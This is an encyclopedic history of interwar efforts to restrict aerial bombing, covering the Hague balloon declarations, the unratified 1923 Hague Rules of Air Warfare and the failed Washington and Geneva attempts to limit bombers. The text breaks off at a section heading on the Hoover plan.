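# Interwar attempts to restrict aerial bombardment and their collapse in the Second World War

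## Bombing and the laws of war before 1922

Between 1899 and 1939 governments tried several times to restrict the bombing of towns from the air. They first agreed a temporary ban on dropping explosives, then drafted a rule about permitted targets, negotiated over limits on the bombers themselves, and finally made public promises to spare civilians. None of these measures held, and within a few years of the outbreak of war in 1939 air forces on both sides were practising area bombing, in which the target is a whole built-up district rather than particular installations in it.

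The first rules on aerial bombing came out of two peace conferences at The Hague. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the first, which met in 1899, before the aeroplane was invented. The second met in 1907. A government normally joins a treaty of this kind in two steps. First its delegates sign the text, which shows that they accept the wording and that the government intends to move towards ratification. Then the government ratifies the treaty by confirming it under its own constitution and depositing a document to that effect, in this case with the Dutch government. Only ratification makes the treaty binding on a state that has signed. A state that did not sign can accede later, with the same effect as ratifying.

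A use rule lets states own a technology but forbids certain uses of it, while a capability limit restricts the number, type or ownership of the machines. The 1899 conference considered proposals of both kinds. Russia wanted to freeze armies and military budgets for five years, and to set a minimum weight and a maximum rate of fire for rifles. The great powers refused. According to *Aerial Bombardment*, a legal history by Royse (1928), the stated objection to freezing small arms was technical. Nobody could say where a permitted improvement ended and a forbidden new weapon began, and no government could prove its compliance without revealing military secrets. A ban on dropping explosives from balloons avoided these difficulties because the enemy would see any breach.

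### The declaration of 1899

The delegates agreed to that ban for a period of five years. The text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces as *Declaration (IV,1)*, extends the prohibition to "other new methods of a similar nature". The ban covered only use, so any party could build as many balloons and airships as it liked.

Russia had asked for a permanent ban, and a sub-committee of the conference at first voted for one. Captain William Crozier, an American military delegate, then proposed limiting the ban to five years. He argued that the balloons of the day drifted with the wind, so explosives thrown from them would probably fall on people who had nothing to do with the fighting and would not help the attacker. (In 1849 the Austrians had sent small bomb-carrying balloons against Venice, and the wind blew some of them back over the Austrian lines.) But he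 thought a steerable craft might strike at the decisive point, shorten the fight and so confine the destruction, and that the delegates had no experience that would justify banning its use permanently. France and Britain supported the five-year term. The Russian delegate asked for at least ten years, then gave way to keep the vote unanimous.

Writers who knew the conference well disagreed about its motives. Frederick Holls, a member of the American delegation, wrote in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900) that the delegates acted "for humanitarian reasons alone", but added that the time limit preserved their liberty of action if inventors made progress. Royse emphasised the second remark, arguing that humanitarian concern played no part and that governments gave up an ineffective weapon for about as long as they expected it to remain ineffective. Steerable airships had already flown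 in France, and the United States Army was paying for experiments with a man-carrying aeroplane. The votes on other weapons fit Royse's reading. Britain and Germany, with large fleets to lose, would have accepted a ban on submarine torpedo boats if everyone else did, while the weaker naval powers insisted on keeping the boats as a cheap defence.

Royse probably overstates the case. The Dutch delegate, General den Beer Poortugael, spoke with some passion against gas and explosives dropped from the air, and the sub-committee first voted to make the ban permanent. But the evidence favours Royse on the main point, because no great power gave up anything it could then have used.

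A smaller disagreement concerns Crozier's own part. Ted Richard, a US Air Force lawyer, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) that one early commentator said Crozier fought for a permanent ban, while Royse says he opposed one. Holls, who attended the conference, also names Crozier as the mover of the five-year limit, which should settle the question in Royse's favor.

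The declaration had a further weakness, in a clause that lawyers took from earlier treaties. It bound its parties only in a war among themselves, and it ceased to bind any of them once a state outside the treaty joined either side. If two parties were at war and both were keeping the ban, and a third state that had never ratified it entered as an ally of one, all three could bomb, including the original two against each other. The clause was there because no government wanted to hold back while an enemy's ally was free to attack it. The more states a war drew in, the more likely it was that one of them would be outside the treaty and so release all the others.

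According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, the ban was in force from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905. Royse gives 1904 as the end date, apparently counting from the signing. In those five years the ban applied to one major war, between Russia and Japan, both of which had ratified it. Neither side bombed from the air, but this is little evidence that the ban restrained them. They had only free and tethered balloons, and a free balloon sent over the enemy's lines would almost certainly not have come back.

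### The renewal of 1907

By the second conference France and Germany had working airships, and France had carried out bombing trials with them in 1905. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. Lord Reay, for Britain, said that war on land and sea was enough and that it would be better to leave the air alone. *The Peace Convention*, a United Press Association report from The Hague that August, gives the committee vote as thirty in favour, five against (including France and Russia) and nine abstentions. Germany made its approval conditional on unanimity, which it could see would not be reached. The German jurist Christian Meurer later called this a diplomatically worded refusal.

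The official list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) shows that twenty-seven of the forty-four states at the conference signed, and that twelve of those never ratified. France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan were among the states that did not sign. This contradicts an essay on the ICRC's blog, *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, which says that only France and Germany refused.

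| Power | 1899 declaration | 1907 declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | did not sign | ratified 1909 |
| United States | signed; ratified, according to American records | ratified 1909 |
| Germany | ratified 1900 | did not sign |
| France | ratified 1900 | did not sign |
| Russia | ratified 1900 | did not sign |
| Italy | ratified 1900 | did not sign |
| Japan | ratified 1900 | did not sign |
| Austria-Hungary | ratified 1900 | signed, never ratified |
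| Ottoman Empire | signed, never ratified | signed, never ratified |

Britain and the continental powers had reversed their positions. Britain had almost no military aircraft, and its dominant navy would be vulnerable if an enemy could fly over it. France and Germany now had military aircraft. Royse's theory predicts this pattern, but it does not explain why Denmark, Sweden and Chile, which had no air fleets to protect, also declined to sign.

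The new version was to run until the close of a third peace conference rather than for another fixed term. *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (UK Treaty Series, 1910) keeps in substance the clause that made the ban lapse in any war that a non-party joined. The declaration therefore had no force when war came in August 1914. Britain, Belgium and Luxembourg had ratified it, but Germany, France, Russia and Serbia were outside it, and Austria-Hungary had only signed. The third conference never met, so the declaration never expired.

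### Undefended places

The states that refused the ban did not claim an unlimited right to bomb from the air. France argued that aircraft were another way of delivering a shell and should follow the same rules as artillery. Article 25 of the Hague regulations on land warfare set those rules. Since 1899 it had forbidden attacking or bombarding towns, villages, dwellings or buildings "which are not defended". The 1907 conference added the words "by any means whatsoever", which the delegates understood to cover bombs from the air. The convention containing this rule applied only if all the belligerents were parties to it, and Serbia and Montenegro had not ratified it when the First World War began. The belligerents still argued about air raids in its terms.

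The test of whether a town was defended made sense for an army about to enter it, because the army needed force only if it met resistance. Shelling a town that the army could simply march into would be pointless cruelty, but if troops held the town against the attacker, bombardment was part of taking it.

An aircraft cannot occupy a town, and a town two hundred kilometres behind the front cannot surrender to one. Without the connection to capture, the test of whether a town was defended could protect military targets and expose civilians. A shell factory in a town with no garrison or guns would be safe, although an enemy would have good reason to destroy it. A large city with a barracks and a few anti-aircraft guns would count as defended, and on a literal reading all of it, including homes and hospitals, would be open to attack. A city that installed guns to protect its people would therefore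 lose their legal protection. It was also doubtful whether any town was "defended" against aircraft, since the guns of the time could seldom stop them.

The law of naval war had already addressed a similar problem. Warships can shell a port without being able to occupy it, and a separate convention of 1907 allowed them to destroy military works, arms depots and workshops useful to the enemy's forces, even in an undefended port. The jurists who met in 1922–23 took up the same idea for aircraft, making the legality of bombing depend on whether the target was a military objective rather than on whether the place was defended.

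### The first bombs

Bombing from aeroplanes began in a colonial war. On 1 November 1911, during Italy's invasion of Ottoman Libya, the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped small bombs by hand on targets near Tripoli. The declaration of 1907 did not apply, because Italy had not signed it and the Ottoman Empire had not ratified it. French airmen bombed rebels in Morocco over the next few years. The declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, so it did not cover colonial campaigns against people whom no party recognised as a state.

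In the First World War all the main belligerents bombed enemy towns. German airships attacked Britain from January 1915, and from 1917 Germany sent aeroplanes as well. The deadliest of these raids, a daylight attack on London on 13 June 1917, killed 162 people. French and British aircraft attacked towns in western Germany. Governments still felt obliged to give reasons for their attacks. According to the ICRC essay, when French aircraft bombed the chemical works at Ludwigshafen in May 1915, France justified the danger to workers and other civilians by pointing out that the factories made the poison gas Germany had just begun to use. Germany maintained that London was a defended city. This was a plausible argument under Article 25, but the article gave towns little protection because any attacker could easily make the same argument.

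Air raids killed few people by the standards of the First World War. German raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain and 275 civilians in Paris, and Allied raids killed 746 civilians in Germany. The total was about 2,300, fewer than an army could lose in a morning. But people were alarmed by where the deaths had happened and by what much better aircraft might do to the same cities in another war.

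### Airliners and the fear of the bomber

Aircraft improved quickly, and many of the new ones were civil. The war had left behind factories, trained pilots and surplus machines, and a daily passenger service between London and Paris opened in August 1919. *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*, a 1920 article in the American Journal of International Law, predicted that air navigation would become one of the most profound influences on modern civilisation. It noted that only twenty years earlier the undeveloped state of flying had helped to persuade governments to accept the balloon ban. Aviation was becoming an ordinary industry, which no government would give up for the sake of disarmament. Airliners were also large, with a long range and a heavy payload, so they might serve as bombers in wartime. In an introduction to Royse's book, Captain J. O. Fisher, an American naval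 officer, wrote that if the nations scrapped all their warplanes, the one with the largest commercial air fleet could take command of the air.

Most airmen and politicians came to believe that there was no defence against bombers. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers would win future wars by breaking civilian morale in enemy cities before the armies had decided anything. The belief that there was no defence was reasonable in practical terms, because before radar a defender had only a few minutes' warning, from observers and listening devices, and the sky was too big to patrol. The casualty forecasts rested on much thinner evidence. In 1924 the British Air Staff assumed, based on the raids of 1917–18, that each ton of bombs would kill or wound about fifty people. It forecast 1,700 deaths in London on the first day of a war, more than German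 bombing had killed in all of Britain during the First World War.

Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and the leading Conservative in Britain's coalition government, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that the man in the street should understand that no power on earth could protect him from being bombed. "The bomber will always get through," he said. The only defence was offence, he added, which meant killing more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy did.

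## The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare

Experts from six governments drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in the winter of 1922–23 to replace the test of whether a place was undefended with one that suited aircraft. No government ever ratified them. The rules allow an airman to bomb only a military objective, meaning a target whose destruction gives a distinct military advantage.

The rules came out of a conference that was mainly about navies. In August 1921 the United States invited Britain, France, Italy and Japan to Washington to discuss limiting armaments, and suggested that they might also look for ways to control "new agencies of warfare". The conference sat from November 1921 to February 1922 and agreed a treaty against poison gas and against using submarines to destroy merchant ships, but it settled nothing about aircraft. Its experts advised that limits on air forces would be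 useless while civil aviation was free to grow, and Britain, France and Italy were not ready to discuss a draft code for the use of aircraft in war. The five powers agreed instead to appoint a Commission of Jurists. According to its *General Report* (1924), the powers asked whether existing law adequately covered the methods of attack and defence that had appeared since the Hague conference of 1907 and, if not, what changes they should adopt.

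John Bassett Moore, an American judge on the new Permanent Court of International Justice, presided over the commission and later published an account of its debates. In *International Law and Some Current Illusions and Other Essays*, Moore (1924) relates that the governments narrowed the work to aircraft and radio by letter before the commission met. They regarded the tank as an improvement on familiar methods of attack, while aircraft and radio seemed to raise new questions. The Netherlands joined as host, and the commission met in the Peace Palace at The Hague from 11 December 1922 to 19 February 1923.

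Each government could send two members. Britain sent Sir Rennell Rodd, a former ambassador, and Sir Cecil Hurst, a Foreign Office lawyer. France sent two law professors from Paris, and Italy sent a senator. The members brought generals, admirals and airmen as advisers, and these officers easily outnumbered the jurists.

### What the delegations wanted

Everyone agreed that the old test was unsuitable for aircraft, which were supposed to be able to hit a particular target and spare the rest of the town. The difficulty was what to do when the target stood among houses.

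The British draft relied on the phrase "military objective" without defining it. The British delegates thought the phrase itself would restrain airmen. The Americans thought it left too much to the individual commander and preferred a list of permitted targets.

American officers had wanted a long list of permitted targets. *The Acting Secretary of War (Wainwright) to the Secretary of State*, a letter of November 1922, enclosed the War Department's draft rules, which would have allowed the bombing of everything within a "combat area" except hospitals, churches, monuments and the like. The area covered all the land within range of the attacker's field artillery, together with the railways, roads and probable routes of march up to 100 miles behind the enemy's lines. Beyond it, airmen could still have attacked steel mills, iron foundries, power plants, gas works, aqueducts, railway stations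 and the building where the enemy's legislature met. The American delegation's draft at The Hague listed far fewer targets.

The Dutch and the Japanese wanted to forbid the bombing of towns and villages outside the immediate area of military operations, whatever the target. The Italians would have allowed attacks on listed targets in distant towns, but only if civilians were not harmed. A crew that could not be sure of this would have had to turn back.

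| Proposal | Military target in a town far from the fighting | Town close to the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| US War Department, November 1922 | lawful for a long list of targets, with "due care" for their surroundings | lawful, except for hospitals, churches and similar buildings |
| Netherlands and Japan | unlawful | no general ban proposed |
| Italy, February 1923 | lawful only if no civilian is hurt | lawful if an important concentration of troops is probably there |
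| United States, February 1923 | lawful for a short list of targets, without "indiscriminate bombardment" of civilians | the same rule |
| Article 24 as adopted | lawful for a short list of targets, without "indiscriminate bombardment" of civilians | lawful if an important concentration of troops is probably there, weighed against the danger to civilians |

Royse, in *Aerial Bombardment*, explained the powers' attitudes by their strength in the air. France had the largest air force in Europe, which British members of Parliament put at about six times the size of their own. Britain had 32 squadrons, 15 of them abroad, and London was within easy range of French aerodromes. Japan and the United States were beyond the reach of anyone's bombers and could therefore be generous. The theory explains Japan's position well enough, but it fits Italy less well. About half the squadrons in the air force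 Italy was building were bombers, yet it proposed a condition that would have ruled out most raids on cities. The theory also fits Britain poorly, since Britain should have wanted the tightest possible rule but proposed an undefined phrase.

A sub-committee under Hurst worked on the problem through January, but no text won a majority. Its members voted unanimously that troops, military works, depots and lines of military communication were proper targets, and none wanted to authorise a repeat of wartime raids on masses of civilians. But they could not agree on the conditions that should protect people living near such targets.

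The full commission took up aerial bombardment on 12 February 1923, with an Italian and an American draft to consider. Moore told the delegates that the public cared more about this question than any other before them. They consulted privately for nearly five hours, then adopted Article 24 unanimously at 7:45 p.m.

The article followed the Italian draft in treating the battle area differently from the rest of the country. It replaced the Italian condition that civilians suffer no harm with the American word "indiscriminate". It also dropped the Italian proposal to make aircraft commanders liable to trial for breaking the rules, leaving compensation from the state as its only penalty.

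### Terror and ransom

Article 22 prohibited bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civilian population", of damaging private property without a military character, or of injuring non-combatants. The commission agreed on it without difficulty, which is not surprising, because the article depends on the attacker's purpose and few governments would admit to the purposes it names. If two raids killed the same number of people on the same street, but one crew had orders to hit a barracks at the end of the street and the other had orders to frighten the residents, only the second crew would have broken the article. The best evidence of purpose would be the orders, which the attacker writes and can keep secret.

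A single raid could also have more than one purpose. Royse quotes French instructions of March 1918, which the American commander in France had translated for his own forces. According to these instructions, the effect of bombing on morale was almost always more important than the physical damage, but it depended on that damage, so crews should destroy as much as they could. An officer following them might bomb a factory to stop its production or to frighten the town, and his orders would read the same in either case. In 1926 the training school of the US Army's air service was still teaching that bombers could weaken enemy morale "by attacks on centers of population". It acknowledged that the laws of war forbade bombing political centres, but described them as likely targets for reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts in answer to an enemy's earlier breach. The bombing articles of 1923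 did not rule out reprisals.

Article 23 prohibited bombing to make a town hand over supplies or money. The practice was more or less obsolete on land, but the naval convention of 1907 still allowed a warship to bombard a port that refused it necessary supplies, though not one that refused it money. The War Department had wanted a similar right for aircraft, which would have let an air force demand any military stores it could use on the spot or carry away, and bomb a town that refused. The commission chose the stricter rule of land warfare. No delegation gave up much, because an aircraft of 1923 could carry away very little.

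### Article 24

Article 24 contains the military-objective test. Its five paragraphs, in the English printed at the time, come to this:

1. Bombing is lawful only when directed at a military objective, "an object of which the destruction or injury would constitute a distinct military advantage".
2. It is lawful only against certain kinds of object. These are military forces, military works, military establishments and depots, factories that are "important and well-known centers" for making arms, ammunition or "distinctively military supplies", and lines of communication or transport that serve military purposes.
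3. Away from "the immediate neighborhood of the operations of land forces", the bombing of towns, villages, dwellings and buildings is unlawful. If airmen cannot attack a listed target without "the indiscriminate bombardment of the civilian population", they must leave it alone.
4. In the immediate neighbourhood of land operations, airmen may bomb a town if they can reasonably presume that the troops concentrated there are important enough to justify it, "having regard to the danger thus caused to the civilian population".
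5. A state owes compensation for death, injury or damage that its forces cause by breaking the article.

Many modern readers encounter the rules in the English version reproduced by the ICRC, the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923). It uses "obvious" instead of "distinct" to describe military advantage, and reads like a translation from the French.

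A lawful target must both offer a military advantage and appear on the list. A wheat harvest helps an army by feeding its soldiers, but wheat in a farmer's barn is not on the list, so an airman may not burn it. Paragraph 3 is less clear. Its opening sentence forbids the bombing of buildings far from the front, which would include munitions factories, yet the next sentence assumes that airmen may attack listed targets there if they can do so without indiscriminate bombardment. The usual way to reconcile the two is to read the opening sentence as a ban on bombing a town as such. A 1934 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute proposed adding an express proviso to that effect, which suggests that its author did not find the point clear.

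#### An engine works at night

Suppose a factory that makes bomber engines stands in a residential district 300 kilometres behind the front, and an enemy squadron sets out to bomb it at night.

A commander must have a lawful purpose. If he orders a raid to stop the supply of engines, he does not violate Article 22, even if he also expects the raid to frighten people living nearby.

The engine works must be a military objective, which is easy to show because fewer engines mean fewer bombers. It must also be on the list of permitted targets. An engine designed for a bomber is probably a distinctively military supply, but the defending side could reasonably object if the same engine also drives airliners. A large works that appears in every trade directory is an important and well-known centre, but a small workshop that makes its piston rings is not, even though the engines cannot run without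 them.

Anti-aircraft guns around the works, which mattered so much under the old test, make no difference to the town's position under the new one.

Because the works is far from the front, paragraph 3 applies, and the squadron may attack only if it can do so without bombarding civilians indiscriminately. Suppose the works is a square with sides of 200 metres, and the squadron's bombs scatter evenly over a circle one kilometre across, centred on the works. The works fills about 5 per cent of the circle, so about one bomb in twenty hits it and the rest fall on the surrounding streets.

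The legality of the raid depends on the meaning of "indiscriminate", which Article 24 does not define. The raid is lawful if the word covers only bombing aimed at nothing in particular, since every crew aimed at the works. It is unlawful if the word covers any bombing by methods that cannot separate the target from the houses, and the squadron must then wait for daylight or better bombsights, or give up the target. A third possible reading is that a raid is indiscriminate when the civilian deaths outweigh the target's military value, which would depend on how many people live inside the circle and how badly the enemy needs the engines. Paragraph 4 requires a weighing of that kind near the front and paragraph 3 does not, which is some evidence against reading one into paragraph 3. Moore's summary of the article repeats the word without explaining it.

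The U.S. Naval Institute article proposed replacing the word with a distance. In densely populated areas away from the fighting, airmen would have to use methods that kept the direct effects of their bombs within a set distance of the target, measured in hundreds of yards. The article left the number for experts to fill in. Its author believed that bombing was already accurate enough for a fairly small limit, but bombing during the war was less accurate than that.

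#### A railway yard, a street of houses and a town at the front

The article also allowed attacks on lines of transport used for military purposes, which in a long war includes most railways. The Italian draft had listed railway stations as well, but the Italians readily agreed to remove them. Moore thought that a station as such had no more to do with moving an army than a travel agency or a ticket office. The deletion offered limited protection, because stations usually stand beside tracks, which were still on the list. Royse pointed out that military stores would pass through the yards of almost every town of any size at some point, and concluded that the clause on transport permitted something close to general bombardment. The article does not specify whether a yard remains a target days after handling a troop train. Under the War Department's draft, airmen were to spare civilian trains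 so far as practicable, but the adopted text has no such clause.

The squadron might instead bomb the terraces where the workers live. Killing the workers or destroying their homes could cut production as much as wrecking the machines, so a commander could claim a distinct military advantage under paragraph 1. He would still break paragraph 2, because houses are not on the list, and very likely Article 22 as well. The original British draft left "military objective" undefined, so under it he could have argued that the terraces were themselves a military objective. People were already making arguments of this sort. Moore complained of a publisher's circular for a book which held that the only non-combatants in future wars would be people physically unable to contribute to the nation's resources. He replied that, since no army can fight without food, this reasoning would make the man who tills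 the soil the most dangerous fighter. The list does not, however, protect the terraces from bombs that are aimed at the works and miss.

If the front moves up to the town, paragraph 4 applies and the town loses most of its protection. The squadron may then bomb the town itself, not just particular buildings, provided that the commander can reasonably presume that enough troops are there to justify the danger to civilians. The Italian draft justified this permission by assuming that the government would already have moved the civilians out or put them somewhere safe. The adopted text omitted that reason, so the permission applies equally to a town still full of people. The naval author thought the wording would not hinder an attacker at all, since nobody makes fine distinctions about a town from which the enemy is firing at him.

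The reach of the rule therefore depended on where the "immediate neighborhood" ended. The War Department had proposed defining the boundary by gun range and miles, but the commission adopted neither measure. Royse thought that the zone of permitted bombing would in practice extend as far as artillery could fire, and German guns had shelled Paris from about 120 kilometres away in 1918. On an island such as Britain, however, if there was no land fighting, paragraph 3 would cover the whole country.

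The phrase also left out navies. The naval convention of 1907 allowed for stray shells hitting a town when a battleship fired on enemy vessels in its harbour. A seaplane launched from the same ship against the same target would be away from any land forces and therefore subject to the stricter paragraph. The naval author argued that this distinction would matter little to a civilian who was hit, and he wanted a single set of rules for all bombardment, whether by guns or by aircraft.

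The attacker made all these decisions, usually through an officer who had poor information and a stake in the answer. The rules set up no body to review a raid, and compensation was due only if someone established that the attacker had broken the rules. British practice stayed close to this. The instructions that the British Embassy, Washington (1939), set out in September 1939 still left commanders to judge whether a troop convoy in a town was worth the risk to the people living there.

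### Hospitals and monuments

Article 25 required commanders to take all necessary steps to spare, as far as possible, hospitals, hospital ships, historic monuments and buildings devoted to worship, art, science or charity, unless the enemy was using them for military purposes. It followed the existing rules for armies and fleets. The defenders had to mark these places with signs that airmen could see by day. Medical buildings were to carry a red cross, and the others a large rectangle divided diagonally into a white and a black triangle. Putting the signs on any other building counted as perfidy.

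A state that wanted protection at night also had to make the signs visible in the dark. But a lit hospital shows an enemy navigator where he is, so hospitals in cities under attack, which most needed this protection, were the least likely to have it.

Article 26 gave extra protection to monuments of great historic value. Italy had pressed for this because enemy aircraft had often attacked its historic buildings during the war. A state could declare a protected zone extending up to 500 metres beyond a monument, but it had to notify the other powers in peacetime and could not withdraw the notice once war had begun. It also had to give up all military use of the monument and the zone, and three representatives of neutral states would check that it complied. No other rule on bombing in the code provided for inspection. Inspection was feasible because the area was small and fixed, and because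 the inspectors would be checking the defender on the ground rather than an enemy's bomb-aimers, whom nobody could have watched in the same way.

### Why nobody ratified

The commission could not bind any government. Moore had told its opening session that it was not a diplomatic body and could only report its conclusions. Under the mandate that the U.S. State Department passed on in 1922, the governments represented were then to confer about accepting the report and persuading other states to adopt it.

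Departments in Washington were still corresponding about the matter in the autumn. The U.S. State Department's *American representation on the International Commission* lists letters to the Secretary of State from the Secretary of the Navy in May 1923 and from the Secretary of War at the end of September. The War Department had some reason to be unhappy with Article 24. Three months before the vote, it had asked for the right to bomb steel mills, foundries, gas works and power plants far behind the lines, and for a zone of nearly free bombing that followed the enemy's roads and railways for 100 miles. The article contained none of this. It is uncertain whether the omission weighed heavily in the American decision.

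The British government published the report in the summer of 1924, after other countries had done so, according to Hansard (1924), the official record of Parliament. In April 1930 Commander Carlyon Bellairs, a Conservative member, asked in the Commons what the government had done to ratify the rules. Frederick Montague, the junior air minister, replied that Britain had taken no steps because it had not been possible to get all the powers concerned to agree (Hansard, 1930). He did not name the powers that had refused or give their objections.

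His answer does show that the British government treated unanimity as a condition. Each power would act only if the others did, so one refusal could stop them all. Similar caution had led to the clause that released every party from the balloon declaration once an outsider joined a war. Royse suggested that the powers also held back because the rules put some check on a highly effective weapon, which was in line with his view of the balloon ban. Events in Britain fit this explanation. In June 1923 the prime minister, Baldwin, announced a plan for a home air force of 52 squadrons. France was the only power with bombers near enough to threaten London, and Britain chose to match French air strength rather than rely on a legal text.

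Very little other law restricted aerial bombardment. The balloon declaration of 1907 bound very few states, as Sir Samuel Hoare, the air minister, reminded the Commons in March 1923 (Hansard, 1923). The rule on undefended towns remained in force, but all six delegations at The Hague had just rejected it as a test of what aircraft could bomb.

### Protection or licence

Moore regarded the rules as a victory for civilians. He pointed out that no delegate, civilian or military, had argued for indiscriminate bombing. Every article on bombing in the rules was based on the distinction between combatants and non-combatants, which some writers since the war had claimed no longer existed.

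Royse thought the restrictions barely hindered an air force, because they mainly forbade what a competent air staff would avoid anyway. He traced military supplies from raw materials to a factory, then to a depot, and then by train to the troops. Airmen could lawfully attack the factory, the depot and the railway. Raw materials were not on the list of lawful targets, but they lay scattered over whole districts, and one raid on the factory that collected them would do the same damage for less effort. Commanders already had instructions in their military manuals not to waste bombs by spreading them over a city. Royse saw that the argument failed for gas, because an attacker who wanted to poison a population would not waste effort by spreading it widely.

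Some later historians of international law go further and argue that the rules were deliberately permissive. They point out that the drafters came largely from states that had already used bombers, and that officers sat beside the jurists throughout. They also stress that a raid's legality under the rules depends on what the attacker meant to hit, so civilians who die near a listed target count as an unfortunate side effect of a lawful act. The marking rules similarly make the people in a hospital partly responsible for protecting it from bombs. The delegates had European cities in mind, although Britain had just put its air force in command in Iraq, where it was bombing villages to police them. On this view, a list of approved targets gave bombing a legal respectability it had previously lacked.

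These descriptions of what the rules would have allowed are fair, but the drafting history is poor evidence that the drafters intended that result. The War Department's draft shows what American officers wanted, and the commission's rules allowed much less. Eleven years later, an author writing for naval officers found the rules too strict and warned that rules which hampered attacks on legitimate targets were "foredoomed to disobedience in wartime". Governments that wanted legal permission to bomb could also have ratified the rules at any time before 1939, but none did.

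A defender of the permissive reading can answer that governments needed no licence, because existing law hardly restrained them. This is a good reply, and whether the rules loosened or tightened the law therefore depends on what the law was before 1923. Compared with the old test, Article 24 exposed munitions works in undefended towns to attack but protected houses in defended towns far from the front, so on paper it loosened some limits and tightened others. Compared with what governments had done in the First World War, the rules were a restraint.

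How strongly the rules restrained bombing depends on the meaning of "indiscriminate". Royse based his view that the rules were loose mainly on the list of targets, while the naval author based his view that they were tight mainly on paragraph 3. If "indiscriminate" covers only unaimed bombing, Royse was right, and a squadron could lawfully wreck a residential district if it was aiming at a factory in the middle. If it also covers bombing too inaccurate to hit the factory rather than the houses, the rules would have outlawed most night raids on cities with the aircraft of the time.

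## Attempts to limit the aircraft themselves

The 1923 rules did not limit how many bombers an air force could own, and relied on officers to choose lawful targets. A limit on the aircraft themselves would have relied less on officers' judgement, because an air force without bombers cannot misuse them, and inspectors could check compliance in peacetime by counting aeroplanes. Governments tried to negotiate such a limit at Washington in 1921–22 and at Geneva in 1932–34, and failed both times. The technical obstacle at both conferences was convertibility, the ease with which civil aircraft could be turned into bombers.

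### Washington, 1921–22

The Washington naval treaty showed that the great powers could limit weapons when they wanted to. It named the seventy battleships and battle-cruisers that the five signatories could keep, and required them to destroy nearly all the others. The conference also asked a sub-committee of experts whether it could limit aircraft in a similar way. The American trade magazine Aviation (1922) published the sub-committee's report, which considered limits on the number, type and use of aircraft.

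*Air Forces* (1921), a summary cabled from Washington and published in the Taranaki Daily News, reported that the experts could not recommend how many military aeroplanes each nation should have, because it was impossible to limit the peacetime aeroplanes that "could easily be converted into war machines".

Suppose two powers agree to keep 300 bombers each, but one also has 50 large airliners and the other has 500. If both fit bomb racks to their airliners when war comes, the first will have 350 bombers and the second 800. To keep the two equal, the treaty would have to limit airliners too, and so restrict a growing industry.

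Merchant ships can also be converted for war, but the naval treaty dealt with them in a single clause. Sir John Salmond (1922), the New Zealand delegate, explained in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the powers promised not to prepare merchant ships for armament in peacetime, except by strengthening their decks to take six-inch guns. They could accept this exception because a liner with six-inch guns was no match for a battleship. Nobody could improvise a battleship either, as the ones Britain was planning before the conference would have cost about £10 million each.

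An airliner with bomb racks was much closer to a purpose-built bomber. The French firm Farman designed its Goliath as a bomber in 1918, sold it as an airliner when the war ended, and later supplied a bomber version to the French forces. Civil fleets were also growing fast. *Aviation* reported that France's had grown from 46 aeroplanes to 258 in three years.

The conference limited only one air weapon, the aircraft carrier, which could be counted like any other warship. Britain and the United States could each have 135,000 tons of carriers, Japan 81,000, and France and Italy 60,000 each. Salmond regretted that the powers had found no way to limit aircraft, and pointed out that the treaty restricted battleships but left aircraft, the most formidable future threat to them, free to develop.

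Convertibility was a good reason for this failure, but some of those involved did not want a limit anyway. In late 1922, when American politicians were discussing a further conference, a cable now in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past reported that the United Press correspondent in Washington had learned that the Navy Department would strongly oppose any attempt to limit aircraft, submarines and auxiliary warships.

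### Deciding what a bomber is

The next serious attempt began in February 1932, when the League of Nations, founded by the victors of the First World War to keep the peace, opened a general disarmament conference at Geneva. About sixty states attended, and Arthur Henderson, a former British foreign secretary, presided. Germany resented the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which forbade it an air force, and wanted the other powers either to disarm to its level or to let it rearm.

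The delegates hoped to ban the most aggressive weapons instead of reducing all weapons proportionally. In April the General Commission, on which every delegation sat, asked the Air Commission which air armaments were the most offensive, the most effective against national defence and the most threatening to civilians. The League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932) contains the reply, dated 8 June.

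The Air Commission agreed unanimously that bombing was a grave threat to civilians, but it could not decide which aircraft to ban. Several important air forces used the same aircraft for bombing and scouting, so the members could not just ban "bombers" and looked for something to measure instead. Eighteen delegations, including the British, French and American ones, thought it was enough to measure unladen weight (the weight of an aeroplane without its crew, fuel or military equipment). Twenty-one others, including those of Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, also wanted to measure engine power and wing area, because an aeroplane with a stronger engine can lift much more without weighing much more. The eighteen replied that an owner could easily change the engine after the inspectors had gone. The commission never settled the matter.

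A weight limit had a worse defect, shown by the commission's own estimates of the useful load an aircraft needed for various tasks. Useful load is everything an aircraft carries beyond its unladen weight, including crew, fuel and bombs.

| Task | Useful load needed |
|---|---|
| Doing serious damage to permanent fortifications | 5,000–6,000 kg |
| Long-range scouting | 3,000–6,500 kg |
| Carrying troops in overseas territories | 3,000–6,000 kg |
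| Attacking a military air base | at least 3,000 kg |
| Attacking troops and convoys in the open | 1,200–3,000 kg |
| Attacking a city with gas or incendiary bombs | any load beyond the pilot |

A crew hardly needs to aim at a target as large as a city, and small incendiary bombs can start large fires. A limit on the size of military aircraft would therefore have banned those able to destroy a fortress while still allowing many that could burn a town. It would also have missed some of the largest aircraft, which were civil. The heaviest civil aircraft of the day could lift about 27,000 kg, compared with about 15,000 kg for the heaviest military aircraft.

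These estimates came from a questionnaire for which the French delegation had also drafted the answers, and twelve delegations voted against including them in the report. France had a large air force and an interest in showing that a defender needed big aircraft. Germany's position was also self-interested. It wanted the commission to declare all military aviation offensive, and it had nothing to lose because it officially had no military aircraft. The commission rejected the German proposal by 22 votes to 7. The peace treaties had also disarmed three of the other countries that voted for it, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria.

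### The Hoover plan and the July resolution

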